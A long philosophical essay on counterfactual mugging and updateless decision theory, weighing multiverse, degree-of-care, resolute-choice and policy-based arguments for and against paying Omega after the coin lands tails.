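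If you send $100 to a stranger abroad, you may never see the good it does, but a real person receives it. The critic thinks paying after tails is different because nobody exists who could benefit.

LessWrong writers often call a person's beliefs the map and the world the territory. Chris Leong objects by asking why anyone should care about a branch that exists only in the map. Proponents may reply that the agent cared about both branches before the toss. The critic can answer that the agent had to plan for both then because it didn't know which would be actual. Its probability of a half for heads measured that ignorance, so that probability no longer applies once the agent knows the result. In a deterministic world the heads branch was never going to happen, so nobody was ever going to receive the $10,000.

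Some proponents answer that the heads branch is real after all. Others answer that it doesn't have to be real to matter.

### If the heads branch is real

Suppose the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics is right, so that every outcome of a quantum event happens in some world, and Omega uses such an event as its coin. Then someone on the heads side is as real as you are and has all your memories up to the toss. Whether that person receives $10,000 depends on what you would do on tails, so the critic's list now includes the +$10,000.

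If the coin is a quantum one, an agent can update in the usual way and still pay. When it sees tails, it learns which branch it is in, but not that the heads branch doesn't exist. An EDT agent that cares as much about its counterpart as about itself will therefore pay, because its paying is evidence that the counterpart has the money. A CDT agent with the same values will refuse, because nothing it does on tails causes anything on heads. The case for paying then rests on altruism and on the correlation between the two branches, so the agent doesn't need to be updateless.

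The quantum reply also depends on how the worlds divide. Let *q* be the share of worlds, weighted as quantum mechanics weights them, in which the coin landed heads. If the agent counts everyone equally, paying is better when 10,000*q* > 100(1 − *q*), or when *q* is above about 0.99%. But Nesov's stipulation about the coin makes *q* practically zero, so the reply fails in his case. The heads branch that a UDT agent cares about in his case is a different way the whole collection of quantum worlds could have gone.

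To argue that that branch is real, a proponent needs a broader claim, such as the physicist Max Tegmark's proposal that every possible mathematical structure exists. *Tegmark's Mathematical Universe Defeats Most Proofs Of God's Existence* explains the idea with the game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to fixed rules. If a supercomputer ran a version of Life that contained a conscious being, the being would have thoughts and experiences. Tegmark claims that the being has them even if nobody ever builds the computer, because the structure only has to be possible. If our world is a mathematical structure, then so is a world just like it in which the coin landed heads, and that world exists too.

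There are infinitely many structures, so a draw cannot give each one the same probability. According to the same essay, the accepted solution is to give simpler structures more weight, so that they in some sense exist more. A prior over branches can then measure how much of reality each branch takes up instead of measuring ignorance, and an agent does not change that amount by looking at a coin.

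Dai has said that Tegmark's multiverse was one of the main inspirations for UDT. In a comment under *Stop doing decision theory without metaphysics*, an essay that urges proponents of FDT to say what they think exists, he pointed out that his first post on UDT had been "pretty explicit about its metaphysical assumptions". It had recommended Tegmark's multiverse as the default setting for a general decision theory, on the ground that we can't rule out the physical existence of all mathematical structures. He added that being updateless about ordinary facts fits very well with the view that all possible worlds exist. If they do, an agent has no obvious reason to drop a world from its calculations merely because it finds itself in another one. (He doesn't think that this works for branches in which mathematics itself is different, since it seems to make no sense to hold that impossible worlds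 exist.)

If Tegmark is right, the critic is wrong that nobody receives the gain, because paying in effect makes one real person $100 poorer and another $10,000 richer. The critic is still right that no signal passes between the two and that the payer never sees the money or learns that it arrived. One can still ask why the payer should care about the other person, as one can about any stranger, but a stranger with the payer's own memories and character has an unusually good claim to the payer's concern.

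Another difficulty is that if every structure is real, then so is the one in which No-mega gives $10,000 to people who would have refused to pay Omega. An agent who pays Omega helps some of its counterparts but deprives others of No-mega's $10,000. To decide which to favour, it needs to know how much weight each group gets, not just that both exist, so its decision still depends mostly on its prior.

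### The argument from simplicity

In 2025, Cole Wyeth, a doctoral student at the University of Waterloo who works on algorithmic probability, discussed with a commenter whether anyone should believe in this multiverse. Wyeth had written a critique of UDT called *Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)*. In it he conceded that updateless agents might theoretically do better than others across a mathematical multiverse, but he saw no direct reason to think one exists. He argued that agents think about many possible computations to succeed in the real universe, and that it may be a mistake to project that way of thinking onto the universe itself. He doubted that any practical agent could form preferences over such a multiverse, and he thought one that did should lose out locally to agents that care only about our universe.

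That last point is weaker than the others. An agent that gives up resources here for the sake of other branches will of course have fewer resources here. We may learn from this which agents we are likely to meet, as Wyeth intended, but a believer in the multiverse will say that it ignores most of the results, which occur in other branches.

Without trying to defend UDT overall, the commenter argued that we can't confidently rule out that the multiverse exists, or is at least something we could care about. We are also so unsure about values in general that we can't rule out that we ought to care about all of it. The commenter concluded that we have to work out how such concern would affect our decisions, if only to give it some weight alongside our other values.

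The commenter appealed to algorithmic information theory to argue that the multiverse deserves more than a token probability. This theory measures the complexity of a thing by the length of the shortest program that produces it. A short program can run every possible program by doing a few steps of one, then a few steps of the next, and repeatedly returning to each to do more. If our universe is computable, that program's output includes it. A program that produces only our universe has to specify our particular laws, so it is probably longer. Similarly, "all the ten-digit numbers" is a short description, whereas a typical ten-digit number has no description much shorter than its ten digits. By this measure, it is simpler to suppose that everything exists than that only our universe does.

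Wyeth replied that he regards the program that runs everything as a convenient fiction. The theory makes the same predictions, up to a constant factor, if one describes it as an ordinary weighted average over hypotheses, so its success gives no reason to take the fiction literally. He also argued that positing a multiverse doesn't really reduce complexity. To predict what you will see, you have to specify where your universe is in the multiverse, and that takes about as much information as you saved. Similarly, telling someone that the ten-digit number you have in mind is on the list of all ten-digit numbers doesn't help them identify it.

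This second answer seems right to me about prediction. It gives the multiverse neither an advantage nor a disadvantage over a single universe, and Wyeth didn't claim otherwise. The commenter thought that the simplicity of infinite collections was a more general point, and challenged Wyeth to define complexity in a way that doesn't make them simple but also doesn't penalise size. When asked how likely it was that the universe is a program that runs all others, part of an infinite mathematical multiverse, or something similar, Wyeth said around 33%. He was fairly confident that a much better-informed reasoner could dismiss the idea, though he had no argument for dismissing it now. He also said that the discussion was starting to shift his intuitions slightly the other way.

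At Nesov's stakes, a 33% credence that the heads counterpart exists can justify paying even if the agent cares far less about the counterpart than about itself. Let *r* be the agent's credence, and let *c* be how much it cares about a dollar for the counterpart compared with a dollar for itself. If the two branches carry equal weight, paying has an expected value of 10,000*rc* − 100, which is positive when *rc* is above 0.01. With *r* at 0.33, the agent should pay if *c* is above about 0.03. Wyeth did not draw this conclusion, and the calculation leaves out No-mega and everyone else in the multiverse. The result also depends almost entirely on the size of the prize. If Omega offered $101 for $100, *rc* would have to exceed 0.99, and no one with serious doubts about the multiverse could justify paying in this way, though a UDT agent would still pay.

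### Weights as degrees of care

Dai's original post offered a way to avoid the question of what exists. He wrote that we might have direct preferences about mathematical structures, in which case the structures don't need to exist physically. An agent could then care about what happens in the heads branch as it cares about anything else.

This changes what the prior is. In the UDT formula, only the product of a branch's weight and its utility affects the agent's choice. The formula doesn't specify whether the weight of one half on heads is the probability that heads is actual, a share of reality, or how much the agent cares about that branch. Dai has asked what such numbers mean and explored the possibility that they express how much the agent cares. On that reading, seeing tails gives the agent no reason to change the weight, because learning where you are needn't change what you care about.

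Dai stated at the outset that the weights this reading relies on exist only if the agent's preferences about one branch are independent of what happens in the others. Someone who only wants humanity to survive in at least one branch violates this condition. To this person, survival in a second branch matters only if humanity doesn't survive in the first, so no fixed weight for the second branch can be right.

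Benja Fallenstein described ordinary updating in similar terms. We usually suppose that an agent updates because its evidence rules some worlds out. Fallenstein suggested that one could instead interpret it as indifferent to what happens in worlds where it doesn't exist as a conscious observer. To see that the two descriptions can give the same choices, put a factor *c*(*b*) for care into the formula:

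V(π) = Σ P(*b*) × *c*(*b*) × U(*b*, π)

If *c* is 1 for every branch, this is UDT. If *c* is 1 for branches that fit the agent's observations and 0 for the rest, the agent ranks its options exactly as it would after updating. (Updating also divides everything by the total probability of what remains, but dividing every option by the same number doesn't change their order.)

Whether you exist in the heads branch depends on who counts as "you". That branch contains a conscious observer with your name and your past who has just seen the coin land heads. If that person is you, then being indifferent to worlds without you gives you no reason to ignore the branch. This indifference reproduces ordinary updating only if "you" means someone with exactly your present observations, which is a narrow way to decide what to care about.

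Dai replied that he could see why someone would reject complete indifference, but he wondered whether an agent might care somewhat less about worlds it isn't in. Or its utility function might combine an updateless concern for others with a concern for itself that shifts as it makes observations. His test was a counterfactual mugging in which Omega asks for $100 on tails and would have paid $101 on heads. The table gives the value of paying, compared with refusing, for an agent that multiplies the heads branch by *c*.

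| Care for heads, *c* | Prize of $10,000 | Prize of $101 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +$4,950 | +$0.50 |
| 0.9 | +$4,450 | −$4.55 |
| 0.01 | $0 | −$49.50 |
| 0 | −$50 | −$50 |

In Dai's case, the fully updateless agent gives up $100 that it actually has for an average gain of fifty cents. An agent that cares nine-tenths as much about the other branch as about its own pays in Nesov's case but refuses in Dai's. I suspect that many people drawn to paying Omega are closer to this second agent and haven't noticed because the prize in Nesov's case is so large. Dai had to consider this intermediate view because he worried about selfish values.

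The care reading has more trouble explaining everyday expectations. If every structure exists, there is one in which the teacup on your desk is about to turn into a pheasant. When asked about this, Dai answered that under UDT he could no longer say he gave it a small probability, but he would still bet a large amount of money against it. If the weights are only preferences, his reason for betting seems to be that we just happen to prefer worlds where teacups stay teacups. Dai suggested that these preferences might be arbitrary, or that something like an objective morality might be behind them. He considered the question open and thought that rejecting Tegmark's idea led to worse ones, such as why one universe should exist and not another.

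Another participant pointed out that a rabbit isn't very clever, yet its body is full of arrangements that make some outcomes likelier than others, in perfect agreement with our idea of probability. Even plants, which have no brains, have such arrangements. It would be strange if all these organisms shared our arbitrary preference for orderly worlds. The reply was that they evolved in an orderly world, where evolution favoured whatever worked. This explains rabbits well, but it assumes a weighting of worlds that no organism chose. If such a weighting exists, probabilities aren't just a record of what anybody cares about.

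An agent can still care about the heads branch to degree one half, but it also seems to need ordinary probabilities to predict what it will see. When it sees tails, the probability of heads drops to zero, while its degree of caring about heads stays at one half. We still need a reason for the agent to decide whether to pay using the degree of caring, which ignores the coin's result, rather than the probability.

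### Omega asks for utility

McAllister's explanation was that the agent doesn't care about the heads branch at all. He imagined a UDT agent that believes only the tails branch is actual and cares only whether its own act there is right. An act is right if it maximises a fixed formula, which the builder wrote into the agent when both results of the toss were still possible. The formula gives heads a weight of one half, but the agent treats this only as a number in the formula. McAllister called such an agent the ultimate deontologist, meaning someone who judges acts by rules and not by their results. It hands over the $100 and is perfectly happy, because it has done the right thing.

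McAllister then replaced the money, which stands in for whatever an agent really values, with utility itself. In this "True Counterfactual Mugging", Omega asks the agent to give up utility. McAllister concluded that the agent can lose dollars to Omega but can't comply with this request, because all its utility comes from doing the right thing, and the right thing is by definition whichever act its formula selects.

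An agent that cares directly about both branches is in a similar position. Even if Omega deals in units of utility instead of dollars, handing them over raises the agent's weighted total across both branches, so the agent gains by its own values despite the loss in one branch. Only an agent that cares solely about the actual branch would really lose by paying, and it has no motive to pay.

This answers the complaint that a UDT agent must be confused or miserable after it pays. But the answer is too easy, because one could also describe a CDT agent as a deontologist whose fixed formula is CDT's, and it would be just as content after refusing. McAllister's formula came from a builder who didn't yet know how the coin would land and who had excellent reasons for choosing it. A person who meets Omega without such a formula can't get a reason to pay from the contentment of someone who has one.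 McAllister offered the formula as a way to imagine what being a UDT agent might be like, not as an argument for the theory, and later restricted it to agents whose preferences about different worlds are independent.

### Can anyone be wrong not to care?

*Stop doing decision theory without metaphysics* criticizes replies that ignore the question of existence. In its blackmail example, Omega threatens to publish an embarrassing secret unless you pay $100, and would not have made the threat if it hadn't predicted that you'd pay. FDT recommends refusing. Everyone agrees that it would be good to become someone who refuses before any threat arrives, but the essay asks why you should refuse if you have already received the threat and have never thought about such cases before.

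The essay finds three ways to make sense of the advice. There may be other branches of reality that your refusal keeps free of blackmail. Your refusal may make the present reality impossible, so that something else happened instead. Or you may be the abstract computation that decides, and not the person who seems to be receiving the threat. All of these are claims about what exists. The author is sympathetic to them, but complains that proponents leave them unstated and argue with their critics about the meaning of "rational" instead. *Decision theory and metaphysics*, the series to which the essay belongs, goes on to argue that the metaphysics needed is true.

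A footnote on the care reading grants that one could care about other realities without believing they are real, but calls this "just a formal trick", on the grounds that nobody cares about a thing they don't at some level believe in. That is a little too strong, since people do grieve for characters in novels, but it is close to true of sacrifice. Few readers would pay $100 to give a character a happier ending in a draft that no one will ever read.

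Several commenters denied that the advice needs any metaphysics. One thought an agent could have ordinary views about what exists and count an act as good if it belongs to the most successful strategy. The author asked in what sense the strategy is successful for an agent that someone has just created and immediately blackmailed, since refusing leaves that agent worse off. Another commenter pointed out that every decision theory considers things that won't happen. A CDT agent thinks about acts it won't perform, and we don't accuse it of believing in them. According to the essay, however, a CDT agent could make any of those acts actual by choosing it, whereas a branch that is already ruled out stays ruled out whatever the agent does. In counterfactual mugging, an agent that sees tails can make it true that it pays or that it refuses, but it can't make it true that the coin landed heads.

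Someone else in the thread compared following UDT to playing poker. In a game against an alien whom you will never meet again, the best strategy may be to roll dice and fold on some rolls. You then fold on those rolls, although raising might have earned more, and no one thinks this means you believe in other worlds. The comparison fails for a reason that no one in the thread mentioned. The poker strategy is a Nash equilibrium, in which neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. If it has you sometimes fold and sometimes raise with the same hand, the two must be worth the same on average against that opponent, or you could gain by dropping the worse one. Following the dice therefore costs you nothing on average, whereas following UDT on tails costs you $100.

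So the care reading has to stand on its own, and we can test it by looking for a fault in an agent that cares only about the actual branch. Suppose an agent wants as much money as possible in whichever branch turns out to be actual. Before the toss it would willingly commit to paying, but if it has made no commitment and the coin lands tails, it keeps its $100. In Fallenstein's terms, the agent has stopped caring about heads, which makes it sound fickle. The usual description is that it wanted the same thing throughout and learned that the coin landed tails. Both descriptions fit everything the agent does, so the first can't show that it has made a mistake.

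Omega also can't exploit an agent that refuses to pay for a certain loss, because the agent ends up with what it started with whichever way the coin lands. The agent does miss a chance of $10,000, and may regret that it had no opportunity to commit itself to paying beforehand. A proponent can try to argue from that regret that an agent should act as it would have committed itself to act. But that is a claim about how an agent's choices at different times should fit together, and an agent doesn't have to accept it merely because some other agent cares about the heads branch.

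## Keeping to a policy after learning which branch is actual

Proponents often support that claim by comparing the UDT agent to someone carrying out a plan. If you insure your house and it doesn't burn down, you have lost the premium, but nobody would conclude that you think you live in the branch with the fire. You made a sensible plan before you knew what would happen, and you stuck to it. On this account, the agent pays Omega because it sticks to its plan, which doesn't require traveling between branches.

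How well the comparison fits depends on whether the agent made a plan and whether it can still back out. Three hypothetical agents each hand over $100 on tails. The bound agent arranged before the toss for the money to leave its account on tails, and it can't stop the transfer. The resolved agent decided before the toss to pay on tails but can still change its mind. The unprepared agent first heard of the game after the coin landed, and it pays because it would have resolved to pay if it had considered the game before the toss.

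The bound agent's loss is not odd, because it accepted an even chance of losing $100 in exchange for an even chance of winning $10,000. The resolved agent did make a plan, but we still need to know whether an old resolution is a reason to do something the agent otherwise has no reason to do. The teleportation charge is strongest against the unprepared agent, which has no plan to keep. It gives up real money for a reward in a branch that did not happen, on the basis of a resolution it never made.

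Nesov's original case is about the unprepared agent. Leong has pointed out that it differs greatly from Newcomb's problem. In Newcomb's problem, an agent that takes one box learns that it was in effect committed to doing so all along, and finds the million. In Nesov's case, an agent that refuses to pay Omega on tails learns that it was never committed to paying, and it is better off on tails because it keeps its money.

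### Resolutions that the agent is free to break

Philosophers were debating whether agents should stick to their plans well before UDT. In *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990), Edward McClennen distinguishes two ways an agent can respond to knowing that it will later want to abandon its plan. A sophisticated chooser predicts what it will want later and avoids plans it wouldn't carry out, while a resolute chooser adopts the plan anyway and later follows it.

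Parfit's hitchhiker, a case named after the philosopher Derek Parfit, shows the difference. You are dying in the desert with no cash. Omega will drive you to the city only if it predicts that you will pay it $1,000 once you arrive, and it can't make you pay. A sophisticated chooser foresees that it would keep the money. Omega foresees this too and leaves it in the desert. A resolute chooser resolves to pay, gets the ride and pays.

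McClennen's resolute choice sounds like what UDT needs, but it requires the agent to be able to defend its plan both when making it and when acting on it, according to *McClennen on Resolute Choice*. The hitchhiker can still defend its plan at the cash machine, because the plan saved its life. In counterfactual mugging, the agent could defend its plan before the toss, but once the coin lands tails, the plan has brought it nothing and is about to cost it $100. McClennen also proposed resolute choice for a narrower purpose. In *Other models of dynamic choice*, a chapter of his book, he describes it as the solution to a problem facing agents whose methods of evaluation don't fit standard expected utility theory. The agent in counterfactual mugging can follow that theory exactly and still have the problem.

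David Gauthier defended a similar idea for dealings between people. His "constrained maximiser" keeps its side of a bargain with others who are disposed to keep theirs, even when it would gain more by cheating, because people who can recognise its character will then deal with it. In *Assure and Threaten* (1994), he proposed a test that a plan must pass at every stage. The agent must expect to do better by continuing than it would have expected to do had it never adopted the plan. The hitchhiker passes this test because it would have died without its plan. The resolved agent fails it on tails because it would keep its $100 without its plan. Carrying out a failed threat also fails the test. Making the threat may be a good gamble, but carrying it out after it fails leaves the agent worse off than if it had never made the threat.

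The two best-known defenders of keeping to plans give UDT little help with counterfactual mugging. Critics say both hold that a way of choosing is rational if and only if it succeeds. That view can't settle whether to pay, because paying succeeds on average across the branches but fails in the actual one.

Another problem for the resolved agent is that its resolution may not hold. In *Against dynamic consistency*, DiGiovanni suspects that people mistake intentions for commitments and so overestimate what their intentions achieve. If you could still decide otherwise, you may not be getting the benefits of a commitment. Suppose that an agent who resolves to pay keeps the resolution after seeing tails with probability *k*, and that Omega correctly predicts whether it will in each case. Resolving to pay is then worth $4,950 × *k* before the toss. An agent that keeps only one such resolution in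 ten gains $495 on average, not $4,950. It therefore has a good reason to strengthen its resolve beforehand, but this gives it no reason to pay once the coin has landed.

### Treating a later self as another agent

Brian Hedden denies that resolutions have any authority of their own. Lenman's *Reasons without Humans*, a review of Hedden's book on "time-slice rationality", sets out the view's two principles. The first, Synchronicity, is that every requirement of rationality concerns a single time. The second, Impartiality, is that when you work out how you ought to be now, you should treat your beliefs about your own attitudes at other times just as you treat your beliefs about other people's attitudes.

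On this view, an agent that resolved in advance to pay is in the same position toward its earlier self as you would be toward a friend who had decided, before the coin toss, that you would pay. Your friend knew less than you do now, because the coin hadn't landed yet.

*Time-slice rationality* applies the same idea to belief. The usual rule for updating relates your present probabilities to your old ones, so Hedden replaces it with a rule about what to believe given the evidence you have now. This removes the rule that tells agents to revise their priors, but it doesn't help UDT, because the agent's present evidence includes having seen tails.

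Some philosophers think Hedden goes too far. *Time-slice rationality and filling in plans* (2017) argues that rationality includes at least one norm that extends over time, which is to fill in the details of plans made only in outline. If you have decided to spend August in Italy, you ought at some point to work out how to get there. A proponent of UDT could say that paying Omega fills in a broad plan to do whatever is best on average. But an agent that had adopted such a plan would count as resolved, and the unprepared agent has no plan to fill in. Someone may also want to be a person who keeps their resolutions. Hedden can allow that this desire gives them a reason to pay if satisfying it is worth $100 to them, but they must have made a resolution first.

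Schwarz reaches a similar conclusion from within CDT in *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)*, which discusses Arif Ahmed's Newcomb Insurance case. The clear box is now empty, and the opaque box contains $100 if the predictor expected you to take only that box. After choosing, but before seeing what is inside, you must bet on whether the prediction was right. A bet on "right" wins $25 or loses $75, and a bet on "wrong" wins $75 or loses $25.

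| Plan | Predicted one box | Predicted two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| One box, bet "right" | $125 | −$75 |
| One box, bet "wrong" | $75 | $75 |
| Two boxes, bet "right" | $25 | $25 |
| Two boxes, bet "wrong" | $175 | −$25 |

When you bet, you are almost sure that the predictor was right, so you bet "right". But each plan that includes this bet does worse than some other plan, whatever the prediction was. Taking one box and betting "right" does worse than taking two boxes and betting "wrong", and taking two boxes and betting "right" does worse than taking one box and betting "wrong". So a CDT agent that decides about the boxes and is confident in the prediction follows a plan it knows is worse than an available alternative.

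Ahmed counts this against CDT. Schwarz replies that you control only what you are doing now, and should treat your future acts like those of another agent. Two players who both defect in a prisoner's dilemma would have done better if both had cooperated, but neither could have made that happen alone. Schwarz argues that evaluating whole plans distorts the situation of someone who can't choose a whole plan.

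This applies even more strongly to the unprepared agent. An agent facing Newcomb Insurance still has one of its two choices to make, whereas the unprepared agent never got to choose a policy covering both sides of the coin. A proponent of UDT can reply that another agent's acts may depend on yours without your causing them, as when two copies of a program play a prisoner's dilemma. That is a good reply to the claim that only the present act matters, but on tails the dependence doesn't bring the agent any money.

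### A plan that nobody made

White (2017) offers the philosophical position closest to the unprepared agent's. He considers a commuter who passes a doughnut shop. The commuter would enjoy a doughnut, and one would make practically no difference to his weight, health or bank balance, but he can reason this way every morning. White argues that a person can be subject to the plan it would have been reasonable to adopt from the outset. On that view, the commuter can't excuse himself by saying that he never planned how many doughnuts to eat.

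UDT requires a plan to be binding even if nobody made it, and the plan in the doughnut example is. But the same person would eat all the doughnuts, in the same branch, so whoever gives them up also gets the health benefit. On tails, the agent that gives up $100 gets nothing in return.

In *Binding and Its Consequences*, Meacham (2010) goes further and states a decision rule very close to UDT. He starts from a case by Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces, each half the size of the one before, and offers them to Eve faster and faster, so that he finishes within two minutes. Each piece is worth its size to her, and the whole apple is worth 1. If she accepts infinitely many pieces, God expels her from Eden, which lowers her utility by 10. Taking any particular piece makes her better off whatever she does about the others, so she takes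 them all and ends up at −9.

If Eve could bind herself to stop after the first hundred pieces, she would keep both Eden and nearly all the apple. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne conclude that her trouble comes from her inability to bind herself, not from a fault in ordinary decision theory. Meacham disagrees, because showing that Eve would be fine in a different situation, where she could bind herself, does not defend the advice she gets in this one.

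He proposes that Eve should do what she would have bound herself to do. Let a strategy *s* specify an act for every decision she might face. His "cohesive" rule ranks strategies by

Σ P₀(*w* given *s*) × U₀(*w*)

where the sum runs over possible worlds *w*, and P₀ and U₀ are her initial probabilities and utilities. She then performs whichever act the best strategy assigns to her present situation. The sum has the same form as the UDT formula, although Meacham says nothing about programs or what predictors run. He is explicit that the rule requires no willpower, foresight or earlier commitment, and contrasts it in this respect with the proposals of Gauthier and McClennen. It therefore covers the unprepared agent.

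Several people asked Meacham why an agent should act on its initial probabilities rather than its current ones. He replied that anyone who takes being reasonable to mean maximising expected utility by current probabilities is assuming that standard decision theory is correct. To those asking why anyone should accept the cohesive rule, he answered that it gives intuitively better advice in cases like Eve's.

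The reply is fair, but it makes the rule depend on the cases. Eve's conduct is certain to leave her worse off in the actual world, and she can foresee this. An agent that refuses Omega on tails is better off in the actual world than one that pays, so the intuition that Eve acts wrongly doesn't obviously extend to refusing. Meacham admits that the rule has awkward consequences elsewhere. Under it, an alcoholic should go to a bar because the best strategy is to go and not drink, even though she expects to drink.

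There is also the question of whose probabilities P₀ represents. Meacham thinks it would be arbitrary to use the agent's first probabilities, and prefers the ones it ought to have if it had no evidence. But no one is ever without evidence, and DiGiovanni objects to appealing to an earlier self who would have wanted to bind you when no such self existed. The unprepared agent is then following the plan of an idealised reasoner with no evidence, which is quite different from a person keeping their word.

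### The counterfactual prisoner's dilemma

Leong and Slepnev independently found a harder case for the updateful agent. Omega tosses a coin, tells you the result, and asks you for $100 whichever way it lands. It then pays you $10,000 if it predicts that you would have paid had the coin landed the other way.

| Policy | Outcome on heads | Outcome on tails |
|---|---|---|
| Pay on both sides | $9,900 | $9,900 |
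| Pay only on heads | −$100 | $10,000 |
| Pay only on tails | $10,000 | −$100 |
| Never pay | $0 | $0 |

Suppose the coin lands heads. If you treat what you would have done on tails as already fixed, refusing saves you $100 whatever you would have done. The same reasoning applies on tails. An updateful agent that reasons this way refuses on both heads and tails and ends with nothing, while an updateless agent ends with $9,900 however the coin lands.

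The updateful agent ends up $9,900 short in the actual branch, so it fails by its own standard of success, whether or not it cares about a branch that did not happen. It falls short because it ignored the branch its observation had ruled out, even though what it would have done in that branch determined what it received in the actual one. This contradicts a principle that many people find attractive, that once you know how the coin landed, nothing about the other outcome can bear on your choice.

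A commenter replied that you can pay in this case without evaluating policies or being updateless. If you play a prisoner's dilemma against your twin, and your room has green walls while the other has blue, the colour shouldn't affect what either of you does. The result of the coin flip shouldn't affect it either, so paying on heads is good evidence that you would have paid on tails, and that Omega will therefore pay you now. Let *d* be the probability that you would pay on tails given that you pay on heads, minus the probability that you would pay on tails given that you refuse on heads. Paying is worth 10,000*d* − 100 dollars more than refusing, so an EDT agent pays whenever *d* is above 0.01. On this account, the case is another Newcomb's problem, and only agents who disregard such evidence end with $0.

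Leong eventually agreed, but suggested making the two sides different by having Omega ask for $200 on tails, so that paying on heads doesn't automatically mean you would pay on tails. Asking for $200 makes little difference, since an EDT agent on tails would still pay if *d* were above 0.02. Asking for $9,000 works better, because *d* would have to exceed 0.9, and many people who would pay $100 would refuse to pay $9,000. An EDT agent may therefore refuse on tails. If it can work this out, it has no reason to pay on heads either, and it gets $0 whichever side comes up. An agent that chooses a whole policy and pays on both sides gets $9,900 on heads and $1,000 on tails.

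So there is a real argument for choosing whole policies, even for agents that want money only in the actual branch. But Leong himself accepts that it doesn't extend to counterfactual mugging. After the coin lands tails, an agent can fully account for what it would do in every situation and how Omega would respond, and still find that it would lose $100 by paying.

Leong could see no obvious position between caring only about one's own branch and averaging over all of them, and took this as support for paying. But there seems to be one. An agent could adopt only policies that, in every branch, do at least as well as never paying. Such an agent pays in the counterfactual prisoner's dilemma, including the $9,000 version, and refuses in counterfactual mugging. The rule may fail for other reasons, but it isn't arbitrary, because two people bargain this way when neither is willing to lose so that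 the other can gain.

### Who is arguing in a circle

Leong also had a long exchange with Demski about whether anything justifies paying on tails. Each accused the other of assuming what he needed to prove.

Demski began with people who are considering now how they should respond to Omega. They can see that both results of the coin toss are possible and that paying does better on average. He argued that it counts against a way of making decisions if it approves of a choice in advance but rejects it when the time comes. You may plan to go to the grocery store and then turn back when you learn that it is closed. But it would be strange to think beforehand that you should go even if it is closed, and then turn back when you learn that it is.

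Leong objected that the agent knows it isn't in the heads branch. Demski called this question-begging, because being in the tails branch settles the matter only if the agent should evaluate its choices after updating. An EDT agent in that branch would endorse refusing to pay, but Demski didn't think this defended EDT. He argued that judging acts by their expected value under the probabilities you hold when you perform them is just applying EDT again, and that any theory can approve of itself in this way. He thought we should judge a theory by how well it does according to the estimates of the person choosing between theories now.

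Leong made the same accusation against Demski. Leong had asked why the agent should take the heads branch into account, and Demski answered that paying does better on average. Leong objected that this average includes the heads branch, so the answer presupposes that the branch counts.

Demski denied that this was his argument. His point was that we do decision theory before we act, to guide what we do later. He added that if one leaves out the possibility of heads, the case is no longer counterfactual mugging, just Omega asking for $100 with no story attached. Leong called the claim about the purpose of decision theory "proof-by-definition". He already agreed that you should commit yourself to paying in future cases, but you can also imagine facing Omega now, without having had time to commit to anything. The story requires only that the coin could have landed heads, and whether that matters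 is the point in dispute.

Both charges of circularity seem correct but limited. Leong admitted he had no argument from first principles for considering only the actual branch, and said he treated it as the default because most people start there. He believed that one should reason updatelessly, but preferred to justify this with the counterfactual prisoner's dilemma, which relies less on philosophical claims that are hard to evaluate. Demski has the stronger argument about what to do in future cases, but Leong had never disputed that point.

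Demski conceded that an unprepared agent that refuses a few such requests before settling into paying is neither clearly rational nor clearly irrational, and that an agent with no chance to learn may reasonably do anything. He thought it was clear only that an agent shouldn't keep refusing forever. He added that evolution or a designer shapes agents, and he saw no difference in principle between that work and thinking ahead. But a designer who already knew that this coin had landed tails would have no motive to build an agent that pays, so the result depends on what the designer knew.

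Leong also considered a version with higher stakes, in which Omega asks you to give up a hand and would have saved your life had the coin landed the other way. Demski answered that if someone would risk great harm to save your life because they trusted you to do the same, you might think it fair to give up a hand to save theirs. This explains fairly well why people honour such bargains, but Leong pointed out that it doesn't apply to an agent that doesn't care about its counterpart.

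### Two questions or one

The proposal that the two sides are answering different questions comes in several versions. MacAskill holds that we can separately assess acts, dispositions, rules and characters, each by its effects, so the best disposition may lead to an act that isn't the best one available. Wyeth divides the subject into three fields. Action theory is about choosing the best act, policy theory is about choosing the best policy when the environment can read it, and agent theory is about building a physical agent with limited computing power. He is fairly convinced that FDT is correct as a policy theory where it applies, but expects it to do better than CDT in very few situations, since real agents are not simple programs that others can copy exactly.

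Another version of the proposal treats FDT as a theory of commitment, separate from decision theory. It recommends committing now to do whatever it would have been good to have committed to. It covers how to make your future self behave irrationally when that would have been worth arranging, and leaves the question of which choices are rational to decision theory. The hitchhiker at the cash machine can say that paying is irrational and pay anyway, out of loyalty to its past self. The commitment theory gives the same advice as FDT without having to describe the most painful choices as rational, such as taking the box with a visible bomb in it in MacAskill's best-known case. Whether people can bind themselves this firmly by an act of will is a psychological question.

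This is a sensible way to describe the resolved agent, who has already made the commitment and now has to pay. It fits the unprepared agent less well. If you first hear of the general commitment when Omega is already asking you for $100, making it may still be wise, since you may meet other predictors. But a commitment that starts with the next case would bring you the same future benefits and save you $100 today. To explain why you should include today's case, a proponent has to claim that you should pay now, which is the claim that the separation was supposed to avoid.

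In *Coherent Care*, Demski argues that the questions can't be separated so neatly. A theory of advice applies to a single decision-point, which consists of the agent's beliefs and values at that moment and the acts open to it. A designer instead asks how well a whole decision procedure performs when a problem requires its use, perhaps several times and in several situations. Given some conditions on which problems are a fair test, the designer favours the procedure with the highest average utility, and in counterfactual mugging that procedure pays.

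A defender of the separation can accept all of this and say that designers are answering the policy question. Demski replies that we must also explain what makes a series of decisions the work of one agent. We recognise an agent by how its many parts serve common purposes. For example, a shark's skin helps it glide through water, a chinchilla's teeth suit the grass it eats, and a heart pumps blood for the rest of the body. Advice that makes an agent's decisions undo one another's purposes is therefore bad advice for that agent.

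An agent can be said to be in conflict with itself if some other procedure would be better for at least one of its decision-points and worse for none. Demski considers this definition reasonable, though not the only option. By this definition, an agent that refuses to pay in the counterfactual prisoner's dilemma is in conflict with itself, because paying on both sides of the coin would leave it $9,900 better off on each. An agent that refuses in counterfactual mugging is not in conflict with itself if it wants money only in the actual branch. It has a decision to make only when the coin lands tails, and there it prefers to keep its $100.

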